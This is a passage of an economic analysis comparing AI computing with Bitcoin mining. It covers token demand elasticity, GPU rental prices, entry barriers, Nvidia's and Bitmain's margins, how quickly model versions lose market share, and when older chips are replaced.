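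Usage has grown much faster still. AI companies measure it in tokens, pieces of text that average a little less than a word. Weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). OpenRouter's revenue typically grew about twelvefold in a year, faster than that of the largest AI developers, although its token count grew no faster than the one Google reports for all its products. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion by April 2026.

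The price of AI models of a given quality has fallen by about 70 per cent a year. Zhang and colleagues find that this happens almost entirely because developers release better or cheaper models, while existing models stay at the same price and quickly lose customers.

OpenRouter's token volume grew almost 14,000-fold in 32 months while the quality-adjusted price fell by about 96 per cent. Dividing one trend by the other gives an elasticity of about 3, but this overstates the effect of lower prices because it includes customers who came for other reasons, such as better models or OpenRouter's own popularity.

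A shorter period reduces this problem. From October to November 2026, according to EconoTimes, paid token use rose by 79 per cent, the average price fell by 39 per cent and spending rose by 8 per cent. The implied elasticity is

ln 1.79 ÷ −ln 0.61 ≈ 1.2

Even this elasticity is probably too high. If usage would have grown by 20 per cent in that month at constant prices, the elasticity falls to about 0.8. The average price also fell partly because customers moved to small, cheap models such as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, whose tokens aren't the same product as a frontier model's.

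The main published estimate is similar. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put the short-run elasticity of demand for language models just above 1 and saw limited scope for lower prices to raise total spending. A short-run estimate leaves out products that companies build later because AI has become cheap, so the long-run figure should be higher. That figure is hard to measure, though, because developers seldom change a model's price. Zhang and colleagues found price changes in only 4.8 per cent of monthly observations of proprietary models.

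The available estimates therefore put AI closer to mining than the usage figures suggest. Most revenue growth seems to have come from A, and only a little from lower prices.

Phillips (2026) argues in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that investors need growth in dollars, not tokens. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the businesses using AI most were also slowing their spending most. Growth of 8 per cent a month would still multiply spending by 2.5 in a year, but the rate in October was 40 per cent.

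Phillips also infers from rising chip rents and falling token prices that AI companies' costs are moving further above their income. That doesn't follow from the two indexes alone, because they measure different things. Let g be the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour, so that in a competitive market a token costs p ÷ g, and let B stand for everything apart from price that affects the demand for tokens. If tokens have elasticity ε, the demand for chip-hours is

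Q = B × g^(ε − 1) × p^(−ε)

Suppose better software triples g. If ε is 2, customers want so many more tokens that demand for chips also triples. If ε is 1, chip demand doesn't change, and if ε is 0.5, it falls by 42 per cent. So token prices can fall while chip rents rise and developers' margins stay the same, if demand is elastic or B is growing. A post in the Technology and Innovation Community of CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, also treats elasticity as the key variable and argues that falling token prices needn't mean weak demand.

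SemiAnalysis argues that demand is inelastic for now, because companies get five to ten times as much value from AI tools as they pay for them. It therefore expects higher rents, which is reasonable in a shortage, but inelastic demand would also make a surplus worse than anything in mining. With an elasticity of 0.5, tripling capacity while A stays the same cuts the rental price by 89 per cent.

### How much of the money comes from customers?

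Some demand for chips comes from people and businesses that pay for AI because they find it useful. Some comes from AI companies spending their investors' money to train future models or serve customers at a loss. Both raise the price of renting chips today, but investor-funded demand will last only if investors keep paying or the companies become profitable.

Nvidia's sales record what builders spend, so they can't be used to separate customers' demand from spending funded by investors. Rental prices can't either. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence of customers' demand, although some of its customers are themselves startups living on investors' money. Wang and Chen cite $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year by the end of that year. Much of the investment had nothing to do with renting chips, so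 the comparison shows only how much more investors put in than one leading developer took in from sales.

Wang and Chen warn that valuations of AI developers may depend on circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys its products. In a related case, IREN, a former Bitcoin miner, buys Nvidia's chips and rents computing back to Nvidia. Nvidia may well need that computing for its own research, but an outsider can learn little from the contract about what anyone else would pay.

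Alphabet and Meta can pay for part of their computing from advertising, so their demand depends less on new funding than that of developers without such a business. If investors account for 40 per cent of A and withdraw while the chips stay in place, the rental price falls by 40 per cent at an elasticity of 1 and by 23 per cent at an elasticity of 2. Like the coin price in mining, this investor-funded demand depends on investor sentiment, which a builder can't easily forecast.

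### What keeps rivals out of AI computing?

AI computing is much harder to enter than mining. A new data centre needs billions of dollars, a very large power connection, and chips that a few manufacturers can make only in limited numbers.

Chips are scarce partly because their components are scarce. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, now makes up 30 to 40 per cent of an accelerator's build cost, up from under 20 per cent two generations earlier, according to IntuitionLabs' *data center gpu prices*. SemiAnalysis also reported a shortage of capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced processors. By April 2026, customers had booked all the computing due to come online before August or September. In September, Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0* that the supply of GPUs "has gone to zero".

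Power takes longer to obtain. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some American regions and four to seven years for a new gas turbine.

Miners look for cheap electricity, but AI builders mainly need to get it soon. In the earlier comparison of mining machines, electricity took 63 per cent of the newer machine's revenue at five cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 draws about 0.9 kilowatts on average, including its share of the server, based on figures from Newkirk and colleagues. At the same electricity price, that costs less than five cents an hour, or 2 per cent of a $2.35 rent. A site with 100,000 H100s would lose about $2 billion of rent if it opened a year late. If its electricity price doubled, it would pay about $40 million more a year, not counting cooling.

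Capital is a further barrier. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that a gigawatt of AI computing costs about $50 billion. The large long-term deals that SemiAnalysis tracks start at around 50 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 chips. At Huang's figure, that much computing would cost about $2.5 billion.

This keeps out small entrants, but the existing builders can still compete with one another. When n equal firms choose their capacity independently and nobody else can enter, a standard result in economics gives the share of revenue they keep as excess profit:

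excess profit ÷ revenue = 1 ÷ (n × ε)

With an elasticity of 1, this calculation gives the same results as the mining contest, in which ten rivals keep 10 per cent of the prize. Five equal builders would keep 20 per cent at an elasticity of 1 and 10 per cent at an elasticity of 2, because each gains more by expanding when demand is more elastic. They would keep even less if they built extra capacity to win a race for better models.

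Long contracts protect a cluster's owner from a fall in rents, but only while the tenant can pay. AI developers rent most of the large clusters for four or five years, and SemiAnalysis estimates that these deals usually lock in an annual return between 10 and 20 per cent for the neocloud. A miner could never fix five years of revenue this way. But contracts also help newcomers overcome the capital barrier, because a neocloud with a signed contract can borrow the money to build, especially if a hyperscaler guarantees the rent.

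### Do the limits protect returns or only delay the fall?

Mining supports the pessimistic answer, that excess profits are likely to be brief. In Bertucci and colleagues' model, they last only about as long as rivals have to wait for machines. SemiAnalysis reports that neoclouds hurried to order hardware in early 2026 before prices rose further, much as miners did with scarce machines in 2021. Such orders worsen the shortage at first and add to supply later.

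Builders can also avoid the wait for a grid connection. Newkirk and colleagues compared grid connections with private gas plants and with solar panels and batteries. They cite an estimate of two years to permit and build a solar site. A solar design wired for direct current was seldom the cheapest source of electricity, but it became the best option in 85 per cent of the American locations they modelled once they counted the value of starting sooner. That share was 55 per cent if gas plants could be ready faster. Their result depends on computing being valuable enough to justify expensive power, so a fall in rents for computing would weaken the case for building that way.

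The optimistic answer is that a chip earns most of its income before rivals can compete, if they need five years to connect to the grid and the chip does most of its earning in four or five. Shortages of power and memory may also persist. If A keeps growing, builders will want more of both each year than suppliers can add, and rents will stay above the cost of new computing even though capacity grows rapidly. Older chips benefit too, since they can run the cheaper models that customers have been moving to. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the cheapest suitable open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, does a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one.

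Even a permanent shortage might not reward the owner of the chips. If grid connections or memory are scarce, the owners of the connections or the makers of the memory can charge more. Someone who buys a chip at a price already raised by the shortage needs the shortage to last just to break even.

Contract prices give some idea of what the market expects. Cape Fear Advisors collected the yearly revenue per megawatt from contracts of different lengths:

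| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year |
| --- | --- |
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million |
| Three years (IREN) | over $20 million |
| Five years (IREN with Nvidia) | $18.2–18.7 million |
| Five years (Nscale, average) | $13.45 million |
| Five years (IREN with Microsoft) | $9.7 million |

At about 480 of the newest chips per megawatt, earning $40 million a year per megawatt works out to $9.50 per chip-hour, which is Nebius's on-demand price for a B300. A builder who paid $50 million per megawatt and kept earning $40 million a year would recover the price of the site in fifteen months, before running costs, not much longer than the eleven months or so miners needed in 2014.

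If a five-year contract at $18.5 million a year reflects the average short-term rent its parties expect, and rents start at $40 million a year, then the parties expect rents to fall by about 40 per cent a year. That is close to the 38 per cent a year by which hashprice fell from January 2022 to November 2025. The parties probably expect a slower fall, because owners accept lower rent in return for five years of guaranteed income, and customers who need chips immediately pay extra. The contracts also date from different times and cover different equipment, which makes the $9.7 million figure particularly hard to compare with the rest.

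The direction of the gap is better supported than its size. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some buyers were paying more than the on-demand price to secure future computing, so they expected the shortage to last or get worse. They were right for at least the next six months. But according to TMTPost, short-term B200 rents rose 28 per cent between May and November, while rents rose 22 per cent on 12-month contracts and only 14 per cent on 24-month contracts. Buyers committing for two years therefore expected the shortage to ease.

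## Who keeps the profits of a computing race?

Chip makers have made the largest known profits in both races, at least while the booms lasted. Makers of mining machines raised their prices when mining became more profitable, and Nvidia now keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after paying the direct cost of its products. The companies that buy the chips need lower costs than their rivals to make lasting profits. AI developers are at the end of the supply chain, and each model they release loses most of its market share within months.

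### How much of the gain do chip makers take?

Miners will pay no more for a machine than they expect it to earn after electricity costs, and makers can't sell for long below the cost of production, so the price ends up between the two. Because anyone can start mining, there is always another miner willing to pay nearly the full expected earnings, and a maker with few machines to sell can charge close to that amount. When makers have plenty of stock, they undercut one another and the price drops towards the cost of production.

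Machine prices have therefore followed mining revenue closely. FXStreet (2022) reports that the most efficient machines cost 87 per cent less in December 2022 than at their May 2021 peak of $119.25 per TH/s, and hashprice fell almost as far from its peak. In 2018, after a similar fall in hashprice, a Financial Times correspondent found shops in Shenzhen selling mining processors for a tenth of the previous December's price, according to Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances*. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Slashes Bitcoin ASIC Prices as Weak Hashprice Pressures Hardware Market* (2025) reports that Bitmain was offering some machines for $3 to $8 per TH/s by December 2025.

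Bitmain's 2018 prospectus allows an estimate of how much of the hardware price the company kept. The table combines hardware sales from cryptonewz (2018) with hardware gross profit (sales minus the direct cost of the products) from Ledger Insights.

| | 2017 | First half of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines sold | 1.62 million | 2.56 million |
| Average price | about $1,400 | about $1,020 |
| Gross profit per machine | about $645 | about $370 |

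In 2017 the average buyer paid about $750 for the production of a machine and $645 towards Bitmain's research, staff, taxes and profit. Two years earlier, the average machine had cost about $470. These averages mix different models, and newer machines did far more work, so they don't give the price of a fixed amount of hash rate. They do show how much of the miners' money Bitmain had left after production costs. Some buyers probably paid more than the expected earnings were worth, since Yaish and Zohar could reproduce the machines' earnings with coins and bonds for less money.

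Bitmain made the same mistake as its customers. It told investors that it had expected coin prices to keep rising in 2018 and had placed large orders for chips. When miners stopped buying, its gross margin (gross profit as a share of sales) fell to 36 per cent, from 48 per cent in 2017 and 54 per cent in 2016, according to Bitcoin Magazine. BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain's IPO (Part 2)* calculates a second-quarter loss of $395 million by subtracting a leaked first-quarter profit from the prospectus's half-year total. The size of the loss is uncertain, partly because BitMEX Research's figures imply a 2017 gross margin of 57 per cent rather than 48, but sales clearly fell to about half their first-quarter level.

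A machine maker's own sales can help end its boom. In its annual report for 2025, Canaan warns that a large increase in the number of machines would raise mining difficulty and reduce miners' returns, which would lower demand for its products. Pulse 2.0's *Canaan* reports $25.3 million of inventory and related write-downs in the second quarter of 2026, and Canaan expected revenue of only $11 million to $15 million in the third.

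### Can Nvidia keep its margin?

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin as 74.8 per cent and its net income as $65.3 billion. Bitmain's gross margin was far lower in every year its prospectus covers, even though Bitmain dominated its own market.

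Wang and Chen call such profits bottleneck rents, meaning that a supplier can charge far more than its costs because everyone needs something few can provide. They treat these profits as real support for Nvidia's share price, since the company has already earned them. It is harder to judge how long Nvidia can keep earning them.

Nvidia's largest customers have a strong reason to look for another supplier, because Nvidia spends about $25 to produce what it sells for $100. Even if a customer's own chip cost twice as much to produce for the same work, the customer would save $50, though it would have to pay for design and software out of that. Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for about a decade, and Amazon (with Trainium), Microsoft and Meta have their own designs too. These companies can replace some of their Nvidia purchases with their own chips and use them to bargain over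 the rest. Miners had no comparable option, because few could afford to design a chip.

If hyperscalers are switching to their own chips, the switch has not yet taken much of their budgets away from Nvidia. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports sales to hyperscalers of $60.1 billion and other data-centre sales of $47.5 billion, the latter up 195 per cent in a year. Combined with the growth in total data-centre sales, these figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71 per cent. That is much slower than the growth in other data-centre sales, but only a little slower than the planned growth in the four largest hyperscalers' capital spending.

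Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next quarter. If its prices stay the same, its costs per unit will rise by about 13 per cent, which higher memory prices could explain. Alternatively, competition from customers' chips could push its prices down by about 12 per cent while its costs stay the same. We can't tell which from the forecast alone, but memory seems the more likely cause because its price has risen so steeply.

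Nvidia has also made much larger commitments to its own suppliers. According to secwatch.observer, these rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter implies about $37 billion in cost of sales, so the commitments would cover more than ten quarters at that rate. Some may run for several years, and Nvidia expects to grow, but a sudden fall in orders would leave it with the problem Bitmain had in 2018.

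### When can an owner of computing power stay ahead?

In the mining contest with equal costs, competition leaves each of a hundred miners almost nothing. Arnosti and Weinberg worked out what happens when costs differ. Let c be a miner's full cost per unit of hash rate, P the hashprice and s the miner's share of the network. The miner stops adding machines at the same point as before, when one more would add no profit:

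P × (1 − s) = c, so s = 1 − c ÷ P

The right-hand side is also the miner's profit as a share of revenue. A miner with a quarter of the network therefore keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, and a miner whose costs are above the hashprice doesn't mine.

This leads to the main result, that a miner whose costs are 20 per cent below another active miner's must have more than 20 per cent of the whole network, however many other miners there are. The higher-cost miner's costs must be below the hashprice, so the lower-cost miner's costs are less than 80 per cent of it, which puts its share above 20 per cent. The same reasoning determines who has to leave. If three rivals have costs 20 per cent below a miner's and five others have costs 10 per cent below, that miner can't stay, because the rivals' shares would then have to add up to more than 110 per cent.

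Arnosti and Weinberg also modeled economies of scale by making rewards proportional to spending raised to a power α slightly above 1. At most α ÷ (α − 1) miners can then take part, even if they all have the same costs. If α is 1.1, the limit is 11 miners. Arnosti and Weinberg cite a study estimating that 11 large organizations controlled more than half of Bitcoin's mining power.

Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021), in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, argue that such models exaggerate concentration, because a miner with cheap power usually has a contract for only a fixed amount of it. In their model, miners first decide how much efficient new hardware to buy and then choose their hash rates, up to a limit. These limits stop the most efficient miners from taking full advantage of their low costs, which leaves room for others.

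The earlier example of ten miners competing for $30 million a day shows how much difference a limit can make:

| | Low-cost miner's share | Its daily profit | Each other miner's daily profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All costs equal | 10% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| One miner's costs 20% lower | 27% | $2.1 million | $200,000 |
| The same, but that miner can't exceed 10% | 10% | $840,000 | $300,000 |

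A lasting cost advantage is worth a great deal even with the limit, but the other miners no longer suffer from it.

Capponi and colleagues also find that new hardware helps small, inefficient miners more than large, efficient ones, because the inefficient miners have more to gain from an upgrade. Hardware that anyone can buy therefore tends to narrow cost differences. They tested one prediction of the model, that capacity limits make hash rate grow less than proportionally to the mining reward, and found a statistically significant relationship of that kind in Bitcoin data.

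Better hardware gives a lasting advantage mainly to whoever makes it. Capponi and colleagues describe a later version of Arnosti and Weinberg's model in which miners can also produce machines, and a single producer ends up supplying all the others. The real industry looks somewhat similar, except that Bitmain, the dominant producer, did little mining. In the first half of 2018, it earned 94 per cent of its revenue from selling hardware, according to CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018).

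### Which AI companies have that kind of advantage?

Cheap electricity is the usual advantage in mining, but it matters little in AI, where power accounts for very little of the price of renting a chip. Early access to Nvidia's chips doesn't give any company much of an advantage either, because Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, is going to the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius as well as to Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

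Designing chips is a more promising source of advantage. Suppose half the cost of a data centre goes to Nvidia, and a hyperscaler's own chips do the same work for half as much (both figures are invented). The hyperscaler's total costs are then 25 per cent lower than those of a rival that buys from Nvidia. If the elasticity of demand is 1, as in mining, Arnosti and Weinberg's result implies that the hyperscaler will have at least a quarter of the market as long as such a rival stays in business. With an elasticity of 2, the minimum rises to half, because a low-cost builder gains more by expanding. Google is probably closest to this position because it has worked on its own chips the longest.

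A second advantage is cheap capital, which all the largest hyperscalers have. A company that finances a five-year asset at 6 per cent a year has to recover about $237 a year for every $1,000 it spends. A company that pays 11 per cent has to recover $271. The first company needs to recover 12 per cent less each year, even if both buy the same chips at the same price. This advantage shrinks when a hyperscaler guarantees a neocloud's rent, because the neocloud can then borrow more cheaply.

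Limits on power and chips have the same effect as in Capponi and colleagues' model. They keep hyperscalers from building fast enough to meet all the demand, so companies with higher costs can still find customers. The 195 per cent growth in Nvidia's other data-centre sales fits this explanation. If those limits eased, hyperscalers could expand and push down rents, which would weaken the high-cost companies' position. A neocloud's high profit during a shortage is therefore poor evidence of a lasting advantage.

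### How quickly do AI models lose their customers?

Developers of AI models might do better, since they sell something that rivals can't simply order from a factory. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models an economy in which robots earn a competitive return while the owners of AI collect a lasting rent of about an eighth of all output. Wossnig assumes this rent rather than estimating it. The best data on what models earn, from Zhang and colleagues, suggest that such a rent would be hard to keep.

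Zhang and colleagues used weekly records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, from February 2024 to October 2026. They treated each release as a separate product, called a version, because its abilities don't change after release. They calculated each version's revenue from its tokens and posted prices, and tracked its share of the marketplace's paid revenue. A version counted as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of those available when it came out. They began measuring four weeks after release to give software developers time to adopt the version.

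The median frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks, three-quarters within twenty, and 96 per cent after a year. The model hadn't changed and its price had rarely moved, so it lost share because other models had become available. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 per cent of paid revenue in early 2025, then lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks when Anthropic released its successor.

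That example is unusual in that most of the lost share goes to other companies. To trace the losses, Zhang and colleagues used older versions with unchanged prices as a reference group. They assumed that these versions' appeal was constant, so any fall in the group's share measured the appeal of everything else. They then divided each version's loss among the products that had gained. Rivals' newer versions took 84 per cent of the loss, and the developer's own newer versions took 14 per cent. Price changes accounted for almost none of it.

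The split depends somewhat on the method. The rivals' share stays between 76 and 90 per cent when the minimum age of the reference group is set anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks, but it drops to 53 per cent when the minimum is a year, which leaves very little early data. If customers prefer to stay with one developer, the share taken by that developer's own newer versions rises to about a third. Rivals remain the largest cause in all of these calculations.

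Zhang and colleagues explain the speed with a simple formula:

rate of share loss = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ measures how strongly buyers respond to a model's capability, s is the version's share and g is how fast its rivals improve. With their estimates, the formula implies a loss of about 94 per cent in a year. The accounting, which doesn't use the formula, gives about 92 per cent for versions still on sale a year later. The rate differs a lot by use. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming and in about seven months in role-play. In translation it doesn't fall during the first year, which the formula doesn't predict.

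### Does a falling share mean falling revenue?

A model version's revenue is its market share multiplied by the size of the market. OpenRouter's market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among versions still on sale at the end of that year, the median version's share had fallen by about 91 per cent, but its revenue had fallen by only 8 per cent.

But if the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the same version's income would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent. These figures also leave out versions that developers had already withdrawn, which lost share faster.

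The marketplace over-represents buyers who switch easily, so the 96 per cent is best read as the rate among such buyers. Its customers are mostly software developers who can change models by editing one line of code, and many use several models at once. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. They also exclude the AI developers' own chatbots, where older versions may decline even faster because the developer usually moves everyone to its new model on release.

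A developer can hold its position much better than any single version of its model can. Anthropic had the largest revenue share on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks by continually releasing new models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's capability lead closes at 39 to 50 per cent a year after a successful release, far more slowly than a version loses its share. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only a few dozen releases.

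Each version must nevertheless earn its money quickly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a version's annual revenue rate a month after launch must be 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost, assuming a gross margin of 60 per cent and a market growing as fast as the large developers' revenue. A version that cost $500 million would need to be earning $1.3 billion to $1.55 billion a year by then. Among ten versions with rough cost estimates, the median earned 2.6 times the cost of its final training run. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research computing in 2025 as on the final runs of that year's models.

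Zhang and colleagues also compared each company's 2025 revenue, minus the cost of computing for customers, with their estimate of how much value its models had lost. Even before staff costs, OpenAI fell short by $0.6 billion to $3.2 billion and Anthropic by $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion. These are ranges because neither company discloses how much of its research spending goes into a single model version and how much into abilities that carry over to the next. OpenAI has a surplus if the cost of serving its non-paying users is left out. Anthropic's revenue has multiplied since then, so the shortfalls may not have lasted.

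### Does the race lead to too much investment?

When a developer improves its model, some of its new revenue comes from rivals' customers, which economists call business stealing. This revenue is a gain for the developer but only a transfer for society, so it encourages companies to invest too much. Developers also don't capture the full benefit to users, which encourages them to invest too little. Whether companies invest too much overall depends on which effect is larger.

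Zhang and colleagues find that the second is larger. If developers set their prices to maximize profit, the comparison depends only on market shares:

business stealing ÷ uncaptured benefit = (1 − s₀ − s) ÷ (1 − s)

Here s is the developer's share of the market and s₀ is the share held by free, open-weight and other minor alternatives. With three equal developers at 27 per cent each and 19 per cent for the alternatives, the ratio is 0.54 ÷ 0.73, or 0.74. For each dollar of benefit that users receive without paying, the developer takes 74 cents of profit from its rivals. The ratio is below one because some new users come from the minor alternatives, and no major developer loses profit when they switch. A small improvement is worth 17 per cent more to society than to the developer, so the race leads to too little investment.

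Bitcoin mining is close to the opposite case, since nearly all of a miner's gain from adding machines comes at other miners' expense. Capponi and colleagues cite work by Biais and others showing that identical miners use more hash rate than would maximize their combined profit.

The result for AI depends on several assumptions, including that a better model takes customers from every alternative in proportion to that alternative's size and that rivals don't change their own investment in response. The benefit to users depends on how they react to prices, which Zhang and colleagues couldn't measure well because developers rarely change prices. Their direct estimate is too low to be consistent with profit-maximizing prices, so they tried a wide range of other values. The ratio stayed below one, ranging from 0.15 to 0.89. The calculation includes the cost of computing but leaves out harms or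 benefits to anyone besides developers and their customers.

In this model, investment falls below the level that would be best for society because users keep so much of the benefit. A developer can therefore create more value for society than it spends and still lose money, so too little investment doesn't mean good returns for investors.

### How much of the spending is defensive?

The argument that AI developers spend too much starts from what happens to a company that stops releasing models. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a developer with 27 per cent of the market would then lose share at a rate of about 87 per cent a year. If every major developer stopped at once, each would lose share to open-weight and other alternatives at only about 41 per cent a year. Measured on the formula's logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the pressure to keep releasing therefore comes from the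 other major developers.

Falling slightly behind is expensive too. If a developer trails equal rivals by 0.3 standard deviations of capability, its share drops from 27 to 14 per cent. In a market worth $100 billion a year with a 60 per cent gross margin, that would cut its annual gross profit from $16.2 billion to $8.4 billion. Avoiding this would be worth up to $7.8 billion a year. If every developer spends to keep up, they all spend the money and their shares don't change. The main difference from miners who upgrade their machines to keep up is that users get better models.

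Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of each year's investment in model versions replaces value that competition has destroyed, and the rest adds to total value.

They also tested whether rivals' reactions could reverse their conclusion about investment, using a game in which two developers decide each month whether to release a new model. When a release costs 0.6 per cent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four times a year, compared with three if the two cooperated to maximize profit. A planner who also counted users' benefits would choose twelve, or six if users respond more strongly to price. At some higher costs, the game has no stable outcome of the kind they looked for.

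This supports their view, but only on the timing of releases. In the game, technology improves at a fixed rate and developers choose only when to release it. They can't spend more on computing to speed up that improvement, though most of the money in the real race is spent on doing so. The game therefore can't show whether defensive spending on data centres is excessive.

Hyperscalers also have older businesses to defend. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from an older business and would lose $20 billion of it to rivals with better AI. Spending $15 billion a year to prevent that is worthwhile, since it leaves the company with $85 billion instead of $80 billion. Its shareholders still see profits fall by $15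 billion, and a forecast that counted only new AI revenue would show no return on the investment.

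## How long do AI chips keep earning?

A version of an AI model loses most of its market share within months, but the chips that ran it can also run its successors. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a version after a median of sixteen months, while cloud companies have kept some chips in service for seven to nine years. A mining machine's working life ends when its income no longer covers its power bill, and at late-2026 rents AI chips earn far more than their power costs. Their owners can still lose money, because that margin may never add up to the chips' purchase price.

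### When does an owner switch a machine off?

Once an owner has paid for a machine, its price no longer affects the decision to run it. The owner gains by running it as long as

revenue per hour > running cost per hour

Miners' running costs are mostly electricity. Belov calculates that, with electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour and at the hashprice of 6 December 2026, the S21 XP still earned enough to pay for its electricity, while the older S19K Pro lost about a dollar each day it ran.

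Nvidia's H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table assumes the chip is never idle and draws a constant 1.4 kilowatts, slightly more than the peak that Newkirk and colleagues allow for, including cooling and a safety margin.

| Machine | Revenue per day | Power at 5 cents | Power as share of revenue | Break-even electricity price |
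| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antminer S19K Pro | $2.28 | $3.31 | 145% | about 3.5 cents |
| Antminer S21 XP | $5.14 | $4.37 | 85% | 5.9 cents |
| H100 | $70.80 | $1.68 | 2% | $2.11 |

The H100's rent could fall by almost 98 per cent and still cover its power, but power is only part of the cost of running it. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the cash cost of running an A100, the H100's predecessor, at about 40 cents an hour, of which 5 cents is for power and the rest is for space in a data centre. If an H100 also costs 40 cents an hour to run, its rent can fall by 86 per cent before the owner should switch it off.

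The purchase price is by far the largest cost. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that over a three-year life, an A800, a version of the A100 made for China, costs 64 cents an hour for the purchase price, 8 cents for power and 6 cents for maintenance, even with electricity at about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour.

This makes a glut of AI chips harder to clear than a glut of mining machines. Miners relieve a glut by switching off inefficient machines, but owners of AI chips have no reason to switch theirs off even after a large fall in rents, so the surplus stays on the market until demand catches up. Suppose someone paid $40,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, and the rent fell to $1.00 an hour. The chip would still make 60 cents an hour after running costs, or about $5,300 a year. The owner should keep running it, but would need more than seven years at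 that rent to recover the $40,000.

### When does a new chip push out an old one?

An owner may have a good reason to remove a profitable chip if it uses power that a newer one could use better. At a site with a fixed power supply, replacing an old chip pays when

(r_new ÷ k_new) − (r_old ÷ k_old) > C ÷ k_new

Here r is a chip's hourly rent, k is the power it needs in kilowatts, and C is the hourly cost of owning the new chip, including a return on the money invested. The site uses all its power either way, so the power bill doesn't affect the comparison.

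Suppose a B200 needs 2 kilowatts and costs $70,000, including its share of the server and network. An owner who wants a return of 10 per cent a year over five years has to recover $2.11 an hour, or $1.05 per kilowatt-hour. The B200 should replace the H100 if it earns at least $1.05 more per kilowatt-hour than the H100 does.

| 2026 | H100 rent | B200 rent | H100, per kWh | B200, per kWh | Difference |
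| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March–April | $2.80 | $3.68 | $2.00 | $1.84 | −$0.16 |
| 7 September | $3.28 | $6.75 | $2.34 | $3.38 | $1.03 |
| 28 November | $2.95 | $9.52 | $2.11 | $4.76 | $2.65 |

The spring prices are from SemiAnalysis's composite index, and the September prices are from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In spring, B200s would have earned less than the H100s they replaced, even if the B200s had been free. By September the owner would have roughly broken even by replacing them, and by late November replacement was clearly worthwhile. The actual change was probably less sudden, because the composite index responds slowly.

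The calculation assumes that rents stay level for five years. If the B200's advantage instead shrank by a quarter each year, it would have to start at $1.64 per kilowatt-hour, and November's advantage would still be large enough.

Many owners can't just swap old chips for new ones. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that new chips may need new buildings, power equipment and cooling, which protects old chips at existing sites from being replaced. An owner who does remove an H100 can move it to a site with spare power, where it only has to earn enough to cover its running cost.

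The replacement rule also helps explain why miners are moving into AI. An S21 XP earns 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, while an H100 earns $2.11. Recovering the H100's $40,000 price over five years, with the same 10 per cent return, takes about 86 cents of that. The remaining $1.25 or so is still many times what the S21 XP earns, though it doesn't account for the cost of converting the building.

### What has happened to older AI chips so far?

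AI chips seldom wear out. People often quote a failure rate of 9 per cent a year, which Zeoli traces to Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faults in the chips and their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, but an interruption usually requires only a restart. At NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced 0.36 per cent of A100s and 0.82 per cent of H100s a year. The H100 figure is based on two replacements in 146 days, so the true rate could easily be three times as high. Even that would be far too low to determine how long a company should keep its chips.

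Google shut down the last P100s in its cloud in September 2026, about nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 from its cloud after eight. Zeoli says chip failure was not the reason in either case. Nvidia had dropped the V100's generation from its main programming software a month before Microsoft retired it, so a chip's life may depend on how long its maker supports it. These examples also come from a time when companies owned far fewer AI chips, and it is much easier to find enough work for a few old P100s than for millions of old H100s.

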